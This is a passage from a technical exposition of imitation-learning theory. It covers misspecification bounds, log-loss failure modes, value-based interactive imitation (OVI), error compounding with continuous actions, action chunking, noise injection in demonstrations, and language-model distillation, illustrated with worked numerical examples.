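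The best policy available to the learner may not resemble the expert's at all. In the cliff road example, the expert takes the narrow road, but the learner's best policy is to take the long road, which gives a gap of 0.2. A learner that copies every expert decision it can will choose the narrow road, fall off and have a gap of 1.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) splits the gap into three kinds of error. Optimization error comes from an imperfect search among the candidates, finite-sample error from too few recordings, and misspecification error from having no candidate that matches the expert. A better algorithm cannot remove misspecification error, which is 0.2 on the cliff road. The other 0.8 that the copying learner loses doesn't fit neatly into this split. It would remain even with unlimited recordings and a perfect search,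 because the training objective favours agreement with the expert over staying on the road.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways training on the expert's states can fail when the learner cannot represent the expert. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole, as the expert does, but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it.

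Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' method repeatedly looks for a reward function that separates the expert from the learner, then improves the learner on that reward. To save time, the learner starts its practice runs from chosen states instead of always from the beginning. They prove that including states that the best policy available to the learner would visit helps. On the cliff road, this means practising on the long road even though the expert never takes it. In their experiments on simulated control and walking tasks, adding data that covered such states improved the results.

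They also give a guarantee for a learner that knows the environment's dynamics. Their algorithm STILE compares the states and actions each candidate would produce with those in N recorded examples, and picks a candidate that is close to them. With discounted rewards, the gap is at most

3/(1 − γ) × (the best candidate's distance from the expert) + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities of each state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 300, so a distance of 0.001 allows a gap of 0.3 even with unlimited data. STILE shows what the recordings make possible, but it isn't designed to save computation.

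### When the expert sees more than the learner

Engineers often train a robot's expert in a simulator, where it can read every position and speed exactly, but the learner has to imitate the expert from camera images. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bound the misspecification that this difference in inputs causes.

Let uₜ be the learner's average uncertainty at step t, meaning 1 minus the probability of the most likely state given everything it has observed so far. Consider a learner that draws one state at random according to these probabilities and does what the expert would do there. If the most likely state has probability b, the drawn state is the true one with probability at least b², so the draw is wrong with probability at most 1 − b², which is at most 2(1 − b). The argument based on the first disagreement then gives, for a total reward between 0 and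 1,

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ 2 Σₜ uₜ.**

If the uncertainty is 0.001 at every step, the bound is 0.2 for a horizon of 100 and reaches 1 at a horizon of 500. The bound doesn't include the number of recordings. A learner that also has to estimate the state probabilities has further error from doing so.

Song and colleagues tested learners on three simulated walking and running tasks, usually giving them the last three images. Networks trained to predict the true state from images kept making errors, especially early in an episode, although limits of the networks or their training may explain part of the error. When they added random noise to the motors, imitating the expert performed worse relative to reinforcement learning directly from images. Their theoretical model shows the same pattern, because the random movements keep renewing uncertainty about the state.

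They also found that changing the expert could reduce the problem. An expert trained with additional motor noise was sometimes easier to imitate, even when the learner's task didn't have that noise. When an expert acts similarly in similar states, confusing those states hurts the learner's performance less.

### Why training can pick the wrong candidate

Even if one candidate is close to the expert, another may have a lower log loss. Suppose there are two candidates for the original road with H = 100, and 1 per cent of drives are foggy from start to finish. The fog candidate copies the expert exactly in clear weather, but in fog it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at each step. The other candidate gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98 at every step in any weather.

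| | Fog candidate | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per episode | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| Squared Hellinger distance D² | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| Performance gap | 1.0 | 57.5 |

With enough recordings, minimizing the log loss selects the other candidate, whose gap is more than 50 times larger, and adding more recordings only makes this choice more certain. A single foggy recording adds 100 × log 10, or about 230, to the fog candidate's loss, although a failed drive loses at most 100 in reward, no more than a drive that fails because of a single error at the start. Counting clustered errors separately therefore affects the training as well as the bound.

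Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how far such choices can go wrong, both for imitation in general and for language models that predict the next token. They look for guarantees of the form

D² of the learner ≤ C × (smallest D² of any candidate) + a term that vanishes with more data.

The approximation factor C measures how much training multiplies the unavoidable error. In the fog example, the log loss multiplies it by about 64. The corresponding bound on the gap depends on D, not D², so for a fixed range of total reward, multiplying the error by C multiplies the unavoidable part of the bound by √C.

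If the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times a candidate's, the log loss has a factor of order H log W/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. Without such a limit, there may be no finite factor, because a candidate that gives probability 0 to even one recorded action has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise.

The dependence on δ comes from unlucky datasets. In a small dataset, a single recording of a very rare kind of drive can make training reject the better candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this risk by training several policies on separate parts of the data and using the remaining recordings to choose among them. This removes the 1/δ from the factor and adds little computation.

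Another fix applies when the learner has access to the expert's action probabilities, as a small language model often does when it learns from a larger one. During training, each candidate's probability for a recorded action is mixed with a tiny share of the expert's. This keeps the loss finite and replaces log W in the factor with log(Hn), where n is the number of recordings.

### Can another training method avoid the factor H?

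The recordings contain enough information to avoid it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant factor. It compares every candidate with every other, using the ratio x of the probabilities they give to a whole recorded episode. Each episode contributes

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1)/(√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The method picks the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the fog example, a clear drive contributes −0.47 when we compare the fog candidate with the other one, and a foggy drive contributes almost 1. The average is −0.45, and lower is better, so the ρ-estimator picks the fog candidate. One disastrous drive can't outweigh many good ones.

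Comparing all pairs is computationally easy for a handful of candidates, and the procedure with separately trained policies uses the ρ-estimator to do this. The comparison is hard for a large neural network because it would require searching for a good policy and its strongest competitor at the same time, with a score that multiplies H ratios together.

Training one step at a time can't achieve a constant factor. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that chooses the policy for step t using only the expert's policy up to that step and its own earlier choices. They construct a problem in which every such method has a factor of at least order H, even if it knows the expert's policy up to the current step exactly. The result also covers forward training, so asking the expert for answers in the learner's states doesn't by itself guarantee a constant factor.

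This lower bound has limited practical importance because the best candidate's D² in the construction is only 2⁻ᴴ, which stays tiny even when multiplied by H. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it doesn't show that they lose much reward.

Rohatgi and colleagues study whether a faster method could avoid the factor for a simple class of language models. The parameters of these models determine the weight of fixed features, which describe the text so far and a possible next token. Gradient-based training learns these models efficiently when there is no misspecification, but under misspecification no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant factor, or even one of order log H. This result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that recovering a hidden parity function from examples with some wrong labels is hard. It doesn't rule out a factor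 such as √H, and it doesn't cover learners that see the expert's probabilities.

For models with only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give a way to improve accuracy by using more computation. Their algorithm learns blocks of K tokens at a time, which lowers the factor to order H/K. It runs in polynomial time if K is constant, but the running time rises steeply as the blocks get longer. With K = H^(1/3), the factor is of order H^(2/3) and the running time is exponential in roughly H^(2/3).

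### Representing values instead of actions

All of these guarantees require a candidate whose behaviour is close to the expert's. Viano and colleagues require only a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that includes Qᴱ, because the learner-first identity contains the learner's states and the expert's action values. The learner still needs the expert's answers in the states it visits, but it doesn't have to reproduce the expert's policy.

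An expert's action values can be much simpler than its policy. In one of their examples, each camera image is a string of n bits, and an arbitrary rule maps the string to a single bit. The expert uses that bit to choose between two safe actions and never takes a third, unsafe one. Even for 10-bit images, a policy class that contains every possible expert needs more than 10³⁰⁰ policies. Yet all these experts have the same action values, because the two safe actions are equally good. Always taking the first safe action would also be optimal, so the example concerns only representation.

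If the expert is optimal, values need not be harder to represent than policies. Given a policy class that contains the expert, Viano and colleagues turn each policy into a function that gives the highest possible value to every action the policy might take and 0 to the rest. Their method works with these functions even though they aren't the true action values.

This shortcut can fail when the expert isn't optimal. Suppose the state never changes, and at each step the expert has a 0.9 probability of choosing an action worth 1 and otherwise chooses an action worth 0. The function gives both actions the same score, so the learner chooses between them at random. Over 100 steps, the learner earns 50 on average, while the expert earns 90.

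Knowing the reward function instead of the expert's action values isn't enough in general. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the rewards exactly but still needs a number of interactions proportional to the number of states. The learner can tell from the rewards which states are good, but not which first action leads to them.

### How OVI works

Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), trains a separate policy for each step, as forward training does. It trains the policy for step t as follows.

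```
run the finished policies for steps 1 to t − 1
    to collect states at step t
ask the expert for one action in each state
start with a policy that picks all actions equally often
repeat K times:
    find the Q in the class for which the expert's actions
        outscore the current policy's by the most
    multiply the probability of each action a in state s
        by exp(η × Q(s, a)), and rescale
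use the average of the K policies at step t
```

The number η controls the size of each update. The proof combines the learner-first identity with a no-regret argument:

1. The gap is the sum over steps of how much the expert's actions outscore the learner's under Qᴱ. The algorithm doesn't know Qᴱ, but Qᴱ is in the class. In every round, the chosen Q therefore gives the expert at least as large an advantage on the collected data as Qᴱ does.
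2. The updates have no regret. If the total reward is at most R and there are A possible actions, the expert's average advantage over the K rounds is at most 2R√(log A/K) in any state.
3. Adding up the steps gives a gap of at most 2HR√(log A/K), plus an error from using a limited number of states and answers.

With H = 10, four actions and R = 1, keeping the first part below 0.1 takes about 55,000 rounds for each step. To reach a gap of at most g with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of expert answers is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

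**H⁵R⁴ log A × log(|𝒬|/δ)/g⁴.**

The bound depends on the number of candidate value functions, |𝒬|, but not on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, halving g multiplies the bound by 16, and with a reward at every step, so that R can equal H, it grows as H⁹. Viano and colleagues note that this dependence on the horizon is worse than for behaviour cloning or DAgger, and they don't know whether it is unavoidable.

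The bound improves to order H³R²/g², ignoring logarithms, if the average of any two functions in 𝒬 is also in 𝒬. For other classes, a variant called OVI+ needs only that many answers because it reuses them across rounds, but the learner still has to run as many episodes as before. Another variant reduces the number of both answers and episodes, but it has to go through a list of value functions that would be far too long for a neural network.

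### Hybrids made from different training rounds

The proof for RAOVI, another variant, uses hybrids that mix policies from different training rounds instead of mixing the learner with the expert. The final policy at each step is an average of K policies, one from each round. Running it is equivalent to picking one of the K rounds at random, independently for each step, and following that round's policy. With three steps and 50 rounds, there are 50³ = 125,000 hybrids, and their average performance is exactly J(L). Picking a single round for the whole episode would generally give a different result.

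RAOVI is meant to work when either of two assumptions holds, with no need to specify which. The first is that 𝒬 contains the expert's action values. The second is that 𝒬 contains the action values of every policy that can be formed by combining training rounds in this way. An earlier offline method, SPOIL, relies on an assumption of the second kind.

Under the second assumption, the proof uses the expert-first identity, which requires the learner's action values. The averaged policy's values may not be in 𝒬, because an average of the training policies is not necessarily one of them. Each hybrid's values are in 𝒬, so Viano and colleagues apply the identity to each hybrid separately and average the gaps.

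The algorithm draws most of its training states from the expert's episodes and a small share from the learner's. The first assumption requires the learner's states, and the second requires the expert's. The guarantee also requires an optimal expert.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

Offline methods can't match this result if the only assumption is that 𝒬 contains the expert's action values. In one counterexample, each drive starts at one of many places, each with two turnings. One turning leads to a north square, where every action earns 1, and the other leads to a south square, where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0. The expert would take the right action at the south square but always drives to the north one. There is no pattern to which turning leads north.

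Either turn is worth 1 if the expert takes over afterwards, so two candidate value functions are enough, one for each action that could be right at the south square. That square never appears in the recordings. From a starting place missing from the recordings, the learner goes south half the time and then picks the wrong action half the time, for an average loss of 1/4. A learner that relies on recordings therefore needs them from nearly every starting place. An interactive learner can drive to the south square once and ask the expert which action is right.

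Viano and colleagues prove a general version for two-step problems with about X states and only two candidate value functions. For any target gap g up to 1/8, every offline method needs on the order of X/g recordings in at least one such problem.

Methods that derive their action probabilities only from the candidate value functions can do even worse. In the example, the values are equal, so these methods give both turnings the same probability, even at places they have seen. Their loss stays at 1/4 even with unlimited recordings. Viano and colleagues prove the same limit with just three states.

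An offline method can still succeed if the expert's episodes include enough visits to the states the learner will reach. Viano and colleagues prove this for SPOIL when the expert is optimal, but they don't think such coverage is easy to achieve in practice.

In a simulated problem of this kind, OVI's performance gap shrank much faster than DAgger's. The total variation distance between the learner's episodes and the expert's fell with DAgger but stayed the same with OVI. DAgger was learning which of several equally good actions the expert preferred, and OVI could reduce its performance gap without learning this.

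### Experiments with shrinking networks

Viano and colleagues also tested learners on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners' networks also had two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units in each. Offline methods received 10 expert episodes, and interactive methods received expert labels on 10 of their own episodes. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

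With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with only 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

The detailed results suggest that the importance of OVI's two ingredients, value functions and interaction, varies by task. On the pole and the two-part arm, the methods that used value functions clearly beat those that copied actions. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, the interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best.

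The version of OVI in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It used the same networks at every time step, ran only 50 rounds of updates at a time and trained on a mixture of the expert's and the learner's states. A network's size is also only a rough measure of what it can represent, and the experiments didn't establish that the smallest networks could represent the expert's action values.

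## What if actions are continuous?

A steering angle is a real number, so two drivers almost never choose exactly the same one. A learner that is a millionth of a degree off at every step has a disagreement rate of 1, the same as a learner that drives straight off the road. The quadratic bound for discrete actions then allows a gap of H, the largest possible.

More data doesn't make the learner match the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider using n exact examples to learn a function whose slope is never steeper than 1. The typical error can fall in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the prediction is practically never exactly right, however large n is. Rounding the angles to a finite set makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can grow as the episode goes on.

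### Distance times steepness

Suppose the expert and learner are deterministic and choose actions Eₜ(s) and Lₜ(s) in state s. A more useful measure is then the distance between the two actions, |Eₜ(s) − Lₜ(s)|. We also need to know how much a small change in the action can change the reward that follows. Let Λᴸₜ be the Lipschitz constant of the learner's action value at step t, which is the most that Qᴸₜ(s, a) can change per unit of change in a. Define Λᴱₜ the same way for the expert's action value.

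Each one-step difference is then at most the steepness times the distance between the actions. The expert-first order gives

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ Σₜ Λᴸₜ × (average over s from dᴱₜ) of |Eₜ(s) − Lₜ(s)|,**

and the learner-first order gives

**J(E) − J(L) ≤ Σₜ Λᴱₜ × (average over s from dᴸₜ) of |Eₜ(s) − Lₜ(s)|.**

In the second bound, Λᴱₜ plays the role of the recoverability constant μ, and it is small if the expert corrects small deviations quickly. We can use held-out recordings to measure only the distance in the first bound, but the steepness in that bound depends on how the learner reacts to deviations, which training on the expert's states doesn't control.

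### The same training error with very different results

Suppose the state x is a car's distance from the middle of the lane, and the action is a sideways shift that the car adds to x. The car starts at 0. The expert always shifts by −x, which brings any deviation back to 0 at once. The learner multiplies the deviation by k and adds a small constant error e, so that

next x = kx + e.

The expert's recordings contain only x = 0, where the expert shifts by 0 and the learner by e. The learner's error on the expert's states is therefore e for any k. Let the reward at each step be 1 minus the size of the new deviation, as long as that size is below 1. The results below are for a horizon of 50.

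| k | Error on the expert's states | Average error on the learner's own states | Deviation after 50 steps | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | e | 2e | 2e | 98e |
| 1 | e | 25.5e | 50e | 1,275e |
| 1.1 | e | 246e | 1,164e | 12,303e |

Both bounds equal the gap in this example. In the learner-first order, the steepness is always 1 because the expert removes any deviation at the next step. The whole difference between the learners comes from the third column. In the expert-first order, the distance is always e, and the steepness at step t is 1 + k + k² + … + k^(50−t). At the first step, the steepness is about 2 for k = 0.5 and 1,164 for k = 1.1.

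With discrete actions, the gap grows at most with the square of the horizon for a given disagreement rate. With continuous actions, it can grow exponentially with the horizon for a given e, until the deviation is so large that there is no more reward to lose.

### A stable environment is not enough

The learner with k = 1.1 may seem unnatural, since it pushes the car away from the middle of the lane. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sensible learners can be forced into this behaviour even in a very forgiving environment.

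Here, an environment is stable if the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially. More exactly, if two copies of the system start a distance D apart and receive the same actions, they are at most CρᵗD apart after t steps, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. The effect of any difference between their actions must fade in the same way. The expert is stable if the same holds when it chooses actions based on the state and disturbances are added to those actions.

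If the *learner* is stable in this sense, there is no exponential growth. For rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of change in the state or action, the steepness of its action value is at most

C(2 + m)/(1 − ρ),

where m is the most that the learner's action changes per unit of change in the state. The horizon doesn't appear. For the learner with k = 0.5, the formula gives 5, and the true steepness is about 2.

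A stable environment and a stable expert don't guarantee a stable learner, however. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. With one choice of numbers, the state has two coordinates, x and y, which change as follows before the action is added:

- In world 1, the next x is 1.2x + 0.3y and the next y is 0.6y − 0.3x.
- In world 2, the next x is −0.95x + 0.3y and the next y is 0.6y.

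Both worlds are stable if nobody acts. Both experts keep x at 0, and while x is 0 they take the same action, which cancels the 0.3y. The recordings therefore look identical in the two worlds.

Suppose a learner copies this behaviour but also adds a × x to the first coordinate, for some constant a. At each step, a small deviation in x is multiplied by 1.2 + a in world 1 and by a − 0.95 in world 2. It shrinks in world 1 only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in world 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a shrinks it in both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the deviation grows by 7.5 per cent per step in both worlds, which multiplies it by 37 over 50 steps.

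In world 1, doing nothing would be safe because the influence of y pulls x back. But the experts' recorded actions cancel exactly this influence, so copying them removes what made the world stable.

The full construction also needs a source of small errors in x. Some episodes therefore start in a separate region where the expert's action is a complicated smooth function that the learner can only estimate. From there, the expert lands exactly on x = 0, while the learner lands slightly off, in states that never appear in the recordings.

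### The exponential lower bound

The theorem assumes that the environment and the expert are smooth, deterministic and stable, and that the learner has n recordings but doesn't know the dynamics. It applies to learners whose average action changes smoothly with the state, whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state, and who look only at the current state. Let eₙ be the lowest total action error on the expert's states that any method can guarantee. Then every method that produces such a learner has, in at least one of the possible problems, an expected gap of at least the order of

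**min(1.05ᴴ × eₙ, a constant that depends on how smooth the learner is).**

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for a horizon of 50, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. Changing the training method or knowing the reward function makes no difference. A loss of this order occurs with at least a fixed probability, so it isn't confined to a few rare episodes.

Knowing the dynamics would help, because the learner could then consider only policies that are stable in the true environment. More varied recordings would also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert is stable and its states are spread out smoothly enough, then for a given training error, ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth policy has a gap that grows only in proportion to H.

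They trained several learners on a simulated version of the hard problem. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error on held-out data fell during training, but the deviation when the policy was run increased. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the environment is stable and random actions don't react to deviations. They attribute the reward swings in Block and colleagues' walking-robot experiment to the same feedback between the robot and an imperfect policy.

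### Which learners escape?

A simpler problem shows how more complicated policies can avoid the exponential growth. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation x by either 1.1 or −1.1, always the same one, and then adds the action. The learner doesn't know the sign. Any smooth, deterministic policy that looks only at x fails for one of the two signs, but several others succeed:

- A policy that alternates between the actions −1.1x and 1.1x picks the right one within two steps. The deviation grows to at most 2.2 times its original size and then disappears.
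- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first transition.
- A policy that flips a coin between the two actions has a one-in-two chance of removing the deviation at each step. The deviation more than doubles each time it fails, but a long run of failures is unlikely.
- A deterministic policy can choose between the two actions according to the size of x, switching ever more often as x approaches 0. This works but isn't smooth.

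Simchowitz and colleagues show that strategies like these also succeed on the problem constructed for their main theorem. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, can vary their randomness with the state, as the coin-flipping policy does. They did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the experiment.

If the environment itself is unstable, nothing of this kind is enough in general. The lower bound becomes min(2ᴴ × eₙ, 1), up to constants, for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, at least 37 for a horizon of 50, so the bound doesn't contradict the one-dimensional example.

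### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, plans a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially in a stable environment.

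Suppose the deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step if the learner doesn't react, but the learner reacts in the wrong direction, adding 0.2 times the deviation it observes. If it observes the deviation at every step, the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. Suppose the learner also wrongly predicts that its actions will halve the deviation at each step. Its planned actions are then 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on times the deviation it observed at the start. If it executes four of them before observing again, the deviation shrinks by about 5 per cent per chunk. If it executes eight, the deviation shrinks by 36 per cent per chunk. The longer chunk gives the environment more time to reduce the deviation before the learner reacts to it again.

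The theorem works the same way. The learner's plan must be stable in its own model of the environment, but this model may be wrong. If the learner executes actions in long enough chunks, the total squared distance between its path and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared training error, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The learner must execute the whole chunk, because if it plans eight actions and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step.

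The theorem suits robot arms whose policy outputs a target position, because a separate low-level controller then moves the arm to the target and makes the system the policy acts on stable. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds the chance of failure using the product of the held-out error and the controller's amplification of errors. In the simplest case, the variance of the position error is proportional to the controller's stiffness divided by its damping. A soft, strongly damped controller can therefore have the better bound even if its actions are harder to predict. This analysis treats the action errors as independent, so it doesn't cover a learner that reacts badly to its own deviations.

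In an unstable environment, chunking can do harm. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, it made performance much worse.

### Is stability the reason chunking works in practice?

The theorem shows that chunking *can* help for this reason, even with a deterministic expert and a learner that sees the full state. Human demonstrations differ from this setting in ways that could also explain why chunking helps.

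*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tests picking the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and on Tool Hang, a difficult assembly task. Each method except the first uses its best chunk length or delay.

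| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |
| Action chunks from several trained policies | 94.1% | 87.6% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy made a decision at every step and still did better than chunking, so the benefit can't come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest three causes.

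The first is that people's actions depend on more than the current state. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused at the handle before pulling. A policy given only the current image can't determine how long the pause has lasted, but one given an older image can. On Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did.

Chunking also helped on tasks where the current observation was just as good a predictor, so there must be a second cause, which is that older observations contain less of the learner's own accumulated error. Suppose the environment neither shrinks nor magnifies deviations, and the learner's action changes by at most as much as the state does. A deviation D then carries over to the next step, and the learner's reaction can add another D, so the deviation can double at every step. In a chunk of ten actions,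 each action can add at most D, so the deviation grows to at most 11D instead of 1,024D. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the worst-case growth over H steps falls from order 2ᴴ to order (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions, and that a delay of k steps gives the same bound.

This second cause is consistent with the stability argument. In the example with the wrong reaction, a learner that always uses the fourth action of the plan it made three steps earlier also becomes stable, and the deviation eventually shrinks by about 7 per cent per step.

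The third cause is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many ages, so it acts like a group of different predictors. This would explain why random delays did much better than a fixed delay on Tool Hang. Random delays also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm. But at 50 to 60 decisions per second, delayed policies couldn't match chunking, perhaps because people don't update their movements that often.

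In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested the first cause by changing the expert. On four simulated tasks, learners that trained on human demonstrations and saw only two frames did best when they executed several actions before looking again. When the expert was a program that used only what the learner could see, executing one action at a time was best. On a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden plans and pauses to the program made it useful again to execute several actions at a time.

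Accumulated error still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the simple program, the learner did best when it executed four actions at a time, but with 200 or more this advantage largely disappeared. A longer memory also reduced the need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with pauses, learners that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best learner that saw two frames.

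These results seem to conflict with *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, in which executing longer chunks helped greatly on Tool Hang even though the expert was a deterministic program and the learner saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner there may have had too little data. They also suggest a possible effect of the expert succeeding only about 70 per cent of the time, since keeping only its successes makes the remaining actions depend on more than the current state.

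### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Since no change to the learner is enough in general when the environment is unstable, what remains is to change the data. The same paper proposes disturbing the expert during some of the recordings:

1. The expert chooses an action.
2. The system adds random noise and executes the result.
3. The recording stores the action the expert chose, without the noise.

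The expert then has to correct these deviations, and the recordings include the corrections. In the lane example, suppose the noise shifts the car by up to 0.1 in either direction. The learner with k = 1.1 and e = 0.0001 had an error of only 0.0001 on the original recordings, but its average error on the disturbed ones is about 0.055. Training can now detect and correct the learner's bad reaction to deviations.

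The method also needs undisturbed recordings. If every recording contains noise, the expert's path shifts slightly, and the learner can keep an error that depends on the noise level however much data it has. With half of the recordings undisturbed, the paper proves that the squared distance from the expert's path is at most of the order of

H/σ² × the squared training error on the mixed recordings,

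where σ is the size of the noise. The environment may be unstable, but the expert must be stable, the policies and the environment must be smooth, and σ must not be too large.

A learner's errors and the noise both affect the state only through actions. The noise therefore doesn't have to push the system in every direction, and it produces the most examples in the directions where errors grow fastest.

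On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. This method needed only one round of data collection, and the learner never had to act during training. Storing the noisy actions instead of the chosen ones ruined the result when the noise was large. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. DAgger did worse because the learner's own attempts were too poor to provide useful states.

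The paper acknowledges that random noise may be unsuitable for robots that do very delicate work. Noise would also be hard to justify on a public road. Kieto's off-centre starts need no noise, but they show recoveries only near the beginning of a drive.

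## What does the method show about distilled language models?

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, the teacher. Here the student is the learner L and the teacher is the expert E. Each token is again an action, and the text so far is the state. When the student is an agent that uses tools such as a web browser, an action can also be a whole turn, and the state includes everything the tools have returned.

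When the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is the success rate and an action's value is the chance of success after taking it. One error can then lower the chance of success by at most 1, so the quadratic bound H²ε shrinks to Hε. Even this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/H.

### Does a long text have to go wrong?

A popular argument holds that language models must fail at long texts. If each token has a probability e of ruining the text, a text of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented the argument on a seminar slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The slide lists independent errors as an assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding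 Argument*, adds a second assumption, that a model can never recover from an error. He accepts the algebra but asks whether trained models fit these assumptions.

Under both assumptions, generating text is like driving on the original road, where the learner can't recover from an error. The formula changes if we drop either assumption.

Let eₜ be the chance that token t makes the text wrong, given that the text was right up to that point. The whole text is then right with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. This equals (1 − e)ⁿ only if the chance is the same at every token. If errors cluster as they did for the fog learner, a student with an average error rate of 0.01 per token can produce a correct text 99 per cent of the time at any length.

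*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into key tokens, which have a higher error rate, and the rest. It cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, with an error rate of 0.01, and the others are always right, the whole text is right 40 per cent of the time. At 10,000 tokens, with 900 of them key, this falls to 0.01 per cent. Confining errors to key tokens slows the decay, but it is still exponential if the number of key tokens grows with the length of the text.

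Recovery makes a bigger difference, as on the returnable road. Suppose a model's reasoning goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, and the model corrects the error with probability 0.1 at each later token. The chance that the reasoning is on track then levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 per cent. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* also points out, without numbers, that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it. Revision helps when only the final answer counts, but not when every line has to be right.

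### A token score in place of the one-step difference

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text it wrote itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by an AI company, describes it as follows:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text.
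3. Each token a in state s receives the penalty log L(a | s) − log E(a | s).
4. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely.

In a given state, the average penalty over the tokens the student might write is the reverse KL divergence, KL(L ‖ E). The forward KL divergence, KL(E ‖ L), averages over the teacher's tokens instead.

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration, and the states do come from the student, as in the learner-first order. The two sums differ only in what they average over those states:

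- **Performance gap:** Σₜ (average over s from dᴸₜ) of [Qᴱₜ(s, E) − Qᴱₜ(s, L)]
- **Distillation loss:** Σₜ (average over s from dᴸₜ) of KL(Lₜ(· | s) ‖ Eₜ(· | s))

The loss measures how unusual the student's choice is for the teacher, but not how much the choice harms the answer. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The penalty is log 10, or about 2.3, whether the token is a harmless synonym or a wrong minus sign that halves the chance of a correct answer.

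The token score can still find the decisive error. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student is asked how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and treats the problem as arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. The learner-first order also assigns the loss to the earlier decisions if the teacher would give the wrong answer after that text, because the last one-step difference is then zero.

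Thinking Machines Lab also uses a discount factor of zero, which ignores a token's effect on later penalties. It says a higher factor is more mathematically correct but found no practical benefit from using one.

The token scores limit the gap. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) applies the performance difference lemma to a final reward between 0 and 1. Each one-step difference is then at most the total variation distance between the two models' token probabilities. That distance is at most √(KL/2). For 1,000 tokens, each with a KL divergence of 0.0001, these limits add up to 7.1, but the gap can't exceed 1.

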